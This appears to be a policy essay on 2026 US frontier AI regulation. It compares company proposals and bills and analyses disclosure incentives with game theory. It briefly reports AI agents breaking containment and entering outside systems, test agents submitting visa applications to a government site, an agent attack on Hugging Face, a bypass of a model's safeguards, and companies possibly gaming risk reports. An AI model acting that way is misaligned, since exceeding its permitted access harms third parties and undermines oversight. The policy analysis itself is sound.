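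The request would have affected the other two companies differently. Meta still had no testing agreement with the government in late June, while xAI had signed one in May. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that xAI's agreement gives Commerce early access to its models, in some cases with safeguards reduced or switched off. xAI could presumably leave that agreement, but a binding process would have made its participation mandatory.

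The two companies had an obvious commercial interest in this. But a rule that would also bind them is different from a request to restrict Meta alone. The complaint about competitors who stay outside a voluntary scheme would also be just as valid coming from a smaller company.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Cohere

Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to this body that it had met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues stress that Google presents this as certification, not a discretionary power to block a model. Officials would therefore have little room to single out one company, but each developer would apparently decide for itself whether its new model was capable enough to need certifying. Google also wants established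 audit firms to conduct annual audits, which would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process. It proposes three procedural protections for the audited companies.

Microsoft's main policy document, from 2023, proposed a new regulator that would license highly capable models and the data centres that train them, with annual transparency reports and advance notice of large training runs. Officials would apply this general licensing requirement one model at a time, so equal treatment would depend on the licensing criteria. More recently, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current American patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

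Meta's position is the furthest from Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and says the United States could lose its lead if a model is delayed "even by a month." He instead wants companies to give the government partly trained models, along with help from technical staff during training. Officials would see a model earlier than under most other plans, but the public would learn much less, because Meta's proposal does not mention external audits and includes little on transparency reports. It is the only one of the five proposals to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

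xAI's views are easier to see in what it has done. Besides its challenge to California's law on training data, it sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's general AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case. The personal newsletter lockestep1776, in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, recounts that the governor signed a replacement three weeks later. The new law dropped the duty of care and the risk assessments but kept disclosure and recordkeeping. Yet xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires more disclosure than any American state does, so it does not object to every rule of this kind.

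Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, published a response asking who gets to define the rules for AI. Pielemeier and colleagues list the response as a competitor's pushback against larger developers' calls for regulation. The question is fair, since several of those developers have offered Congress or the states detailed plans for regulating Cohere's market.

### Anthropic's split from Google and OpenAI in Massachusetts

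A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI.

OpenAI wants independent audits in every state law, and Google supports yearly ones, so the dispute can hardly be over whether outsiders should check developers at all. But the Massachusetts evaluators would come three times a year and judge the risk itself. A developer that accepts an Illinois-style audit of whether it kept its promises could reasonably fear an evaluator who can find those promises inadequate. Anthropic's framework, with its assessors and its power to block, is closer to the Massachusetts approach than Google's plan is.

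The proposal would treat all large developers alike, so these three companies disagreed about how demanding a general rule should be, and perhaps about whether a state should write it.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx explains that the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and be audited yearly on whether they followed it. Very large ones, which pass high thresholds for both revenue and AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether following the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company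 uses the model internally.

If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the government could restrict a model first and give the developer an administrative review afterward. Court review of the provisional order would be limited, except on constitutional claims. This emergency power is a firm-specific measure within a general law, with conditions and a procedure that the June order to Anthropic lacked.

The newsletter objects that a shortage of verifiers could keep companies out of the market as effectively as a ban if only three organisations qualify and each appointment takes nine months. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to examine the supply of verifiers every year. The strictest checks would also apply only to companies that already earn billions, so a startup would not need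 a licensed verifier.

According to the same newsletter, which cites the Washington Examiner, OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself, and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough.

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a narrower bill on 24 September. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for "certain AI companies", according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). A statute like this would let the FTC act against a company for failing to disclose, without proving deception or unfairness, and would impose the same duty on every company it covers.

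State legislators have resisted any federal law that would displace theirs. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states, including 98 Republicans, signed a letter against the leading preemption draft at the time, according to the newsletter lockestep1776. The newsletter itself supports a national standard, arguing that fifty legislatures cannot sensibly regulate how companies develop a model because a company trains it once, in one place, and then serves it everywhere.

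### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because of its rules on evaluators, blocking models and state law.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluators, but they need no licence and can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft also does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

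To stop a dangerous model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

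Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave in place state laws on subjects such as child safety. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. By October, eight states suing OpenAI had asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's draft would probably rule out such orders.

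Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act lacked. He attributes its weaknesses to Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, saying the company fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about enforcement against everyone.

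### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog. He said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

Cimino said that the power to block a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He compared blocking a model to urgent workplace safety cases, in which courts can act quickly, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, and letting only Commerce seek that approval would spare developers conflicting orders from different states.

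The protection has a large gap, though. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Commerce would therefore still not have to go to court before sending a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first, through a formal procedure that the company could then quickly challenge in court. He also noted that even workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. Both sides want a fast process that involves a court, but they differ on whether the model stays available while the judge decides.

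Cimino's biggest concession was on state law. He said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down a model. Depending on the wording, the Massachusetts proposal might then survive a federal law.

He also defended the definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic took from California law, but said it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz complained that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall far below the definition's thresholds. This criticism is only partly right, since the draft, according to Cimino, separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

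### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

Amodei then published what *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It would apply to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Sensitive material could go to evaluators or regulators instead of the public.

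The outline also calls for testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for evaluators inside each company who have nearly the same access as employees. Under its last two principles, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and authorities could stop training or deployment if safeguards fell behind capabilities.

Infocom reports that Amodei wanted all this to be mandatory because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk. He also said that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability.

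| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Three tiers of developer | Frontier developers | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Disclosure | Large developers publish a safety framework | Includes reports when a model breaks out and enters outside systems | Risk assessments, partly confidential; serious incidents made public |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
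| Stopping a model | Emergency restriction first, limited court review afterwards | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Authorities, under a defined procedure |
| State law | Displaces state frontier laws, with exceptions | The same, and stops states suspending models over catastrophic risk | States may go further in most areas |

The outline is stricter than the draft on most of the points that drew criticism, but it lists principles rather than clauses like those disputed in October.

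Mowshowitz welcomed the position on state law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he suspects that xAI and Meta could game any required risk report without much difficulty, and that Anthropic could too, given its separate framework for California. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a friendly evaluator, but it would not help if most qualified evaluators had the same funders.

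Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than any of the companies. They have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The administration's position

The Trump administration began the year more concerned with state laws than with disclosure. In its March blueprint, it asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports. States would keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz noted that the blueprint contained no transparency requirement, so it would have removed SB 53 and the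 RAISE Act without replacing them.

The administration then relied on voluntary arrangements. When it kept its framework for reviewing models secret in August, critics warned that Washington might be deciding who got a head start, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but nobody can enforce them in court. The commitments are the same for every signatory and do not apply to companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft.

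On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk (2026), one of the force's main priorities is how companies report incidents, and it is considering making those reports mandatory. Clayton said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat".

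He gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. Nobody was hurt, so the state laws would almost certainly not have required a report. If the task force recommends a rule that covers such cases, it will have to define an incident much more broadly than the states do. Clayton also wants candid dialogue that doesn't hold companies back, so the task force could recommend something milder than a legal duty.

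### Where each party stands

| Party | Whom a rule should cover | What companies should disclose | Can officials act against one company? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Companies at or near the frontier | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Yes, under a defined procedure | May be stricter in most areas |
| OpenAI | The whole industry, by capability threshold | Safety frameworks, incidents and audits | Unclear; wants consistent standards | A bridge to a national standard |
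| Google | Developers releasing significantly more capable models | Certification to an industry-funded body; yearly audits | Prefers certification to a power to block | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft (2023) | Highly capable models and their data centres | Yearly transparency reports; notice of large training runs | Yes, through licensing | Criticises the current patchwork |
| Meta | Frontier laboratories, through cooperation | Partly trained models, to the government | Opposes review before release | No stated position in its main proposal |
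| xAI | Signed the voluntary Accord | Opposes California's training-data duty | Accepts government testing by agreement | Sued to block Colorado's AI law |
| FRONTIER Act sponsors | Developers in three tiers of size | Safety frameworks and audits | Yes, in an emergency | Displaced on frontier AI, with exceptions |
| Trump administration | Companies that volunteer, for now | Mandatory incident reports under consideration | Has done so through export controls | Should not regulate AI development |

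## Should the law treat all frontier developers alike?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want federal rules that bind every frontier developer, and their critics suspect a commercial motive. Even if the critics are right about the motive, they could be wrong about the law, so the arguments need to be judged on their merits. Treating developers alike means applying the same criteria to all of them, even if a company with a more dangerous model then has more obligations.

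### When only one company has to disclose

The competitive argument for a common rule assumes that one company's disclosure helps other companies, while the company that discloses bears the burden alone.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each publish their test results and incidents or keep them private. Each disclosure is worth 2 to each developer, because both learn which safeguards fail and benefit if the public trusts AI more. The developer that discloses also loses 3, through staff time, bad publicity and help to its competitor.

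| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A stays silent | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If developer B discloses, developer A gets 2 by staying silent and only 1 by disclosing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 1 by disclosing. A is better off silent either way, and so is B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if both disclosed.

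Now suppose the law requires only A to disclose. B still does best by staying silent, so A gets −1 and B gets 2. Together the two companies gain 1 compared with no disclosure, but B's information stays private and A is worse off than if there were no law. A therefore has an incentive to disclose as little as it can, or to fight the duty in court. If the law requires both to disclose, each gets 1, which explains why a company might sincerely lobby for a rule that restricts it.

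A rule that binds both companies works only if a company would lose more by breaking it than the 1 unit it gains by staying silent. If each unit in the table is worth $50 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would not change either company's choice.

The same problem arises between countries, because an American law may not reach a Chinese developer. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. Dario Amodei responds by proposing tighter export controls, which he says would preserve the American lead and let companies develop models more carefully. But foreign competition is a better argument against long delays than against disclosure, because an incident report takes a company days to write and officials can keep sensitive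 details confidential.

### When companies disclose without a law

In the game, nobody rewards a company for being open. Suppose instead that a company takes customers worth 2 from its competitor when it alone discloses. If A discloses and B does not, A now gets 1 instead of −1, and B gets 0 instead of 2. Whatever B does, A gets 1 by disclosing and 0 by staying silent, so both companies disclose voluntarily. The same would happen if the customers were worth any amount above 1.

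The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a broader result in 1981. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their finding that all the information comes out if the party holding it can prove any true claim.

Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and customers know the range but not who has which score. If every developer stays silent, customers treat each model as an average 3, so the developer with a 5 publishes its score to stand out. The remaining four now average 2.5, which gives the developer with a 4 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with a 1 is silent, and customers can infer its score. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked this way in AI, companies with good news would disclose voluntarily, the others would have to follow, and a disclosure law would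 add little.

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed research on healthcare, education and finance and found that unraveling often fails in practice. There are several explanations, and most apply to frontier AI.

Cost is one reason a developer may stay silent. Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 0.75 points. The developers with 5, 4 and 3 still publish. The developer with a 2 would be left with 1.25 if it published. If it stays silent, customers cannot tell it from the developer with a 1 and value both at 1.5, so the two least safe developers disclose nothing. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, find that managers whom investors know to be well informed also disclose only sufficiently good news. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), where readers understand disclosures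 imperfectly, companies again disclose only above some threshold of value, although all of them disclose if the cost is low enough.

For unraveling to work, customers must also know that a company has evidence it could withhold. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* notes that unraveling fails when others don't know how much evidence a company has and the company cannot prove that it has none. Customers then cannot distinguish a developer that never tested for loss of control from one that tested for it and withheld a bad result.

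Companies may not disclose even when disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when customers want different things from a product, a company may hide the product's quality, whether high or low. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that if there is a possible outcome in which only some companies disclose, full unraveling, in which all of them do, fails a test that theorists use to rule out implausible outcomes.

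These models also assume that the audience for disclosure can reward or punish the company. With frontier AI, many of the people at risk are not customers. An escaped agent might attack a hospital that has never bought anything from the agent's developer, so the developer might not lose any sales as a result.

Amodei thinks competition can still improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but at least one example is public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that Amodei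 committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators desks and laptops in its offices, and that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI within a day.

A company can announce a commitment to admit evaluators as good news, but it has no such reason to publicize a failed containment test. Transparency scores fell in 2025 even though the largest developers were competing hard for staff and customers. The game therefore fits bad news better than good news. Companies will announce their evaluators without being told to, but they will report failures only if required to, and a duty on one company leaves the others' failures hidden.

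### Whether targeting discourages testing

Suppose a developer tests a new model, finds that it can break into well-defended networks, and tells the government, which restricts the model. A competitor with an equally capable model never ran the test and keeps selling it. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to test less or to disclose less of what they find.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a milder form of this problem. Once a company has information about the risks of its product, consumers are better off if it must disclose it. But companies gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold bad results, so society can be better off without a duty to disclose. If having to publish bad results discourages testing, the prospect of losing the product should discourage it more.

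Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had taken a more favourable view of mandatory disclosure. Using an earlier model, he concluded that people spend too much on finding out what things are worth when disclosure is voluntary, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. The two results are compatible because extra searching is wasteful in some markets and valuable in others. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability can add safeguards, so the greater risk with frontier models is usually that companies search too little.

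Whether a government should restrict the companies that report depends on how far reporting falls and how much the restrictions achieve. Let *q* be the share of dangerous capabilities that companies find and report when a report brings no restriction, and *r* the share when it does. Each report is worth *B* to the public as a warning, and each restriction prevents further harm worth *R*. Leaving aside the cost of the restrictions themselves, the policy does more harm than good when

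*r*(*B* + *R*) < *qB*.

If the warning and the restriction prevent the same amount of harm, the policy backfires once reporting falls by more than half, for instance from 80% of cases to below 40%. If the restriction prevents nine times as much harm as the warning, the policy backfires only if reporting falls from 80% to below 8%. Restricting the reporter is therefore easiest to justify for the most dangerous capabilities, where a warning alone achieves little, and hardest for near misses, where the warning provides most of the benefit.

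An individual company calculates differently. Suppose reporting a finding would lead to a restriction that costs the company $200 million in sales, and the finding has a one in four chance of being exposed if the company conceals it. The company will report only if exposure would cost it more than $800 million. The fines in the state laws are far too small to raise the cost of exposure to that level. Whistleblowers and auditors help by making exposure more likely. Pielemeier and colleagues find that both Anthropic and OpenAI support whistleblower protection across the industry.

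The law can also require independent testers to examine every frontier model under the same conditions, so that a company cannot avoid a result by not running the test. The company could still limit its own exploratory research, which matters because outside testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Liability also affects the incentive to disclose. In the working-paper version of their article, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find that the advantage of voluntary disclosure persists if companies pay only for harm they negligently cause. Under strict liability, where they pay regardless of fault, companies no longer mind revealing risks, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent. Strict liability is therefore attractive for ordinary harms, but it would help less with a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

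The events of 2026 are only weak evidence that companies have become less candid. Amazon, not Anthropic, told officials about the way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the June order did not punish a company for reporting on itself. The order may have made developers more careful about which outsiders test their models, but OpenAI still publicly gave Astra its highest cyber rating in September.

American aviation offers an example of legal protection for people who report risks. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, does not use these reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of it another way.

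A similar promise to AI developers could stop officials from fining a company for what it reports, but it couldn't guarantee that they would leave a dangerous model on sale. In the example above, the company stands to lose $200 million from the restriction, so waiving a $1 million fine would barely affect its decision about whether to report. It would lose less if its competitors faced the same scrutiny. Protection for reporters therefore works best alongside a common rule: after each report, officials would test every comparable model and restrict all those with the same capability. The company that reported would still lose sales during the restriction, but fewer of its customers could switch to an equally dangerous model that nobody had tested.

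### Favouritism and retaliation

Two courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic. The wider argument for general rules is that they give officials less freedom to choose their targets, and so fewer chances to retaliate.

Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He held that people who obey general rules, written without regard to their particular case, are not subject to anyone else's will. The legislator doesn't know whom the rule will affect and has to obey it too. A politician who wants to hurt one developer through a general rule must burden its competitors as well, and they will object.

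Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) supports a more modest claim. Fuller described eight ways to fail at making law. The first is to have no rules, so that officials decide every case as it arises. People can't follow such a law because they can't learn in advance what it requires. This fits the complaint about the June order, which came without a published standard that other developers could apply to their own models. But Fuller treated the idea that a law should name no one as a separate question of fairness. A published order to one company, with clear terms and enough time to comply, would avoid several of the eight failures.

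Hayek's argument is weaker in an industry with so few companies. Legislators know exactly which developers each clause will affect, and his argument relied on their not knowing. A rule worded generally can also affect developers very unequally. If every developer had to be able to switch off all copies of its model, a company that sells access through its own servers could comply, but a company that publishes its model's weights could not.

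Hayek accepted laws that apply only to a class of people if most people inside the class and most people outside it think the distinction is justified. A revenue threshold for frontier developers meets this test fairly well. OpenAI, whose revenue is above the $500 million threshold in California's law, has urged other states to copy that law. a16z, which speaks for startups below such thresholds, also favours them in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*.

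Officials regain much of their discretion when they apply a general law, because they choose which company to investigate first and how hard to press it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving them even more discretion at first. Because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still new, it proposes starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", and having regulators closely oversee how each developer complies. The requirements would become more specific as regulators learned more.

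This advice is sensible for safety measures that nobody yet knows how to specify, but officials can decide separately what a broad principle means for each company, even when it applies to all of them on paper. Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendation, including that regulators have limited expertise and that developers can cope with uncertainty. They do not list the assumption that officials will treat companies impartially, which was in serious doubt by the end of 2026. They do allow that some duties could be specific from the beginning. Disclosure duties are good candidates because defining what a report must contain is easier than defining a safe model.

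The argument for generality is weaker still when officials keep their criteria secret. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, by its chief executive Aidan Gomez, gives an example from finance. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it recognised three rating agencies. According to Gomez, it never published how another company could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. A competitor could not show that it met the standard, or that officials had applied it unfairly. Developers under the White House's unpublished review framework are in much the same position.

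General wording therefore prevents little more than the crudest favouritism. Catching subtler favouritism requires criteria that developers can read and an independent reviewer who checks that officials apply them evenly.

### Companies that pose different risks

The best argument for treating companies differently is that they pose different risks. One may be the first to build a model with a dangerous capability, and another may have had several serious incidents. Holding every company to the requirements appropriate for the riskiest wastes money and attention, but requirements designed for the safest don't adequately protect the public from the others.

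Supporters of targeted duties assume that officials can identify the riskier company. A publicised incident at one company is also evidence about companies that haven't had one, particularly if they train and test their models in similar ways, so it may not show which company is riskier. Suppose reviewing a year of agent logs costs $10 million, and finding a serious fault would prevent $100 million in harm. After an incident at company A, extending the review to company B is worthwhile if the chance that B has the same fault is more than 10%. Anthropic and Meta disclosed containment failures within days of OpenAI's in July 2026, so the chance was probably well above 10%.

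A general rule can also account for differences in risk by requiring more from companies as their models become more capable, or after an incident. The table gives an invented example.

| What happens | Extra disclosure | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains a model above a compute threshold | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports | When the company no longer has such a model |
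| A model passes a set level on a common hacking test | Full results to the government before wider internal use, then monthly updates | When the regulator raises the level |
| An agent enters outside systems without permission | Root cause within 30 days, and access to logs for outside investigators | After a year without another serious incident |

Suppose a rule places extra duties on any developer whose model reaches a set level of hacking ability, and A's model reaches it in March and B's in September. For six months only A has the extra duties, as it would under a targeted order. B acquires them automatically in September, whereas under a targeted order it would not have them until officials issued a second order, which they might not do.

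American banking law has worked like this since 1991. As a bank's capital falls through a series of fixed levels, it must first submit a plan to rebuild its capital, then accept tighter restrictions, and finally, in most cases, hand control to the authorities. Congress introduced the system after regulators let failing savings institutions stay open for years, so it restricts leniency as well as harshness. In 2011, however, the Government Accountability Office found that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the financial crisis, partly because a bank's measured capital often falls only after the bank is in trouble. A hacking score could also fail as a trigger if companies learn to keep it low or if the danger lies in some other ability.

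The thresholds will also look arbitrary. LawAI compares them to a speed limit, which could as easily be 66 miles per hour as 65, but argues that they let governments keep burdens proportionate. That answer is good enough if crossing a threshold adds a monthly report, but less convincing if crossing it takes a product off the market, because a tiny difference in a score would then determine whether the product could be sold.

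Extra duties after an incident also bring back the problem of candour, since the company with the best monitoring will find the most incidents. The rule can reduce this problem by attaching the duties to the event, no matter who discovers it, and making them last longer if the company concealed it. In the example, the extra duties might last six months for a company that promptly reported an intrusion and three years for one that hid it.

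Graduated duties can replace most, but not all, targeted disclosure orders. A legislature cannot set a level for a capability that nobody has imagined, and some questions concern facts that only one company has, such as when its engineers first noticed an agent leaving its test environment. An investigation suits those questions. When its findings probably apply to other companies, the regulator should add a general duty instead of requiring one company to report regularly on a permanent basis.

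### Emergency orders that expire

Speed remains the clearest advantage of a single-firm order. Commerce needed about a day in June, while Congress has taken much longer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes US AI legislation as largely stalled but thinks the new Democratic majorities could pass a bill over the next few years, even if the White House resists.

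The comparison is fairer if it covers the years after a statute passes. Officials must learn that something is wrong before they can issue an order, whereas a standing duty requires developers to report without being asked. If an agent breaks into a network at a company nobody suspects, officials may find out sooner through a 72-hour reporting rule than through any order. A general law can also include emergency powers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

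Emergencies will still arise before legislators finish, or outside what they planned for. An official could then issue a temporary order to one company that lapses unless the government extends the same requirement to others in the same position. A workable version might run as follows:

- On the first day, the company receives the order along with written reasons, and the public gets a version without classified details.
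- Within a week, the company can ask a judge to suspend the order.
- Within 30 days, officials check whether comparable models have the same fault.
- After 90 days, the order ends unless officials have proposed a general rule or shown a judge that the danger is specific to this company.
- After a year, it ends in any case unless the general rule is in force or the judge renews the finding.

Similarly, US drug law lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. The ban covers everyone who handles the drug, and lapses after two years, or three with an extension, unless officials complete the ordinary procedure. The government can therefore act while a drug is spreading, but must justify the ban later to keep it.

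Temporary powers can persist. In 2018 the government temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-related drugs, and Congress repeatedly extended the ban before making it permanent in 2025. An expiry date achieves little if officials find it easier to renew an order than to write a rule. Requiring a judge to approve each renewal would help, though judges often defer to the government on national security.

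A regulator facing a 90-day deadline might also propose a poor general rule just to keep a necessary order in force. The proposed rule should therefore go through the usual public comments while the order continues, which is why the example allows a full year.

Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days, so a 90-day limit would not have affected it. The requirement to publish reasons and check comparable models would have mattered instead. The limit would matter for what followed, because neither Commerce's power to reimpose the licence requirement nor Anthropic's commitments have a public end date.

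### Rules that suit the largest developers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall argues that Anthropic could use AI safety rules to keep out competitors, because a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup can't. It compares this to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accuses the leading developers of wanting a cartel.

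The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective way to slow AI down, because it covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. A common duty works in the two-company game for the same reason. The article argues that covering every company would also favor incumbents, since only rich companies could comply. The same rule could both bind unwilling companies and favor incumbents.

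Gomez's objection is narrower. He writes that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. He gives the example of rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated and gave top ratings to securities based on risky mortgages before the 2008 crisis. He also recalls that carmakers won an exemption from European competition law in 1985 after arguing that only they could judge who was qualified to sell and repair such complicated machines. According to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, and considers Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules a warning sign.

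Gomez's objection applies mainly to private agreements among the leading developers and to an approved list of evaluators that newcomers cannot join, so it is compatible with a common disclosure law that a legislature writes in public. He has an interest in the outcome because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but his example of the rating agencies doesn't depend on his motives.

The state laws reserve the expensive duties for large developers, which weakens the claim that disclosure laws crush startups. Dranove and Jin point out that economists have long debated whether licences protect quality or keep competitors out, whereas disclosure does not directly affect who may enter a market. Disclosure can even help newcomers. They cite the conventional view that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the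 1970s. A small AI developer with a very safe model might similarly benefit from standardised reports that customers could compare.

The airline example is therefore a good argument against letting a regulator decide who may release a model, but a weak argument against requiring developers to publish test results. Several of the 2026 proposals include both measures, such as Anthropic's June framework and Amodei's November outline, so a legislator could reasonably support the disclosure provisions while questioning the power to block a model.

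Thresholds protect small companies less well once they grow. A developer whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would take on all of a large developer's duties the following year, just as it became a serious competitor to the incumbents. Introducing those duties over two or three years would make the change less abrupt, but during that time a company with a dangerous model would disclose less than its competitors.

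Open-weight developers are a harder case. Townhall says that Meta's open models, which trail the best closed models by about four months, have the most to lose from a federal approval process. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, by Townhall's figures, so it can afford an audit. Atkinson (2025) argues that open-source developers use talk of democratisation and innovation to seek exemptions that their closed competitors aren't offered, and that they haven't really disrupted the industry's dominant companies. He concludes that the same legal standards should apply to everyone. He seems right about disclosure before release, while the developer still controls its model.

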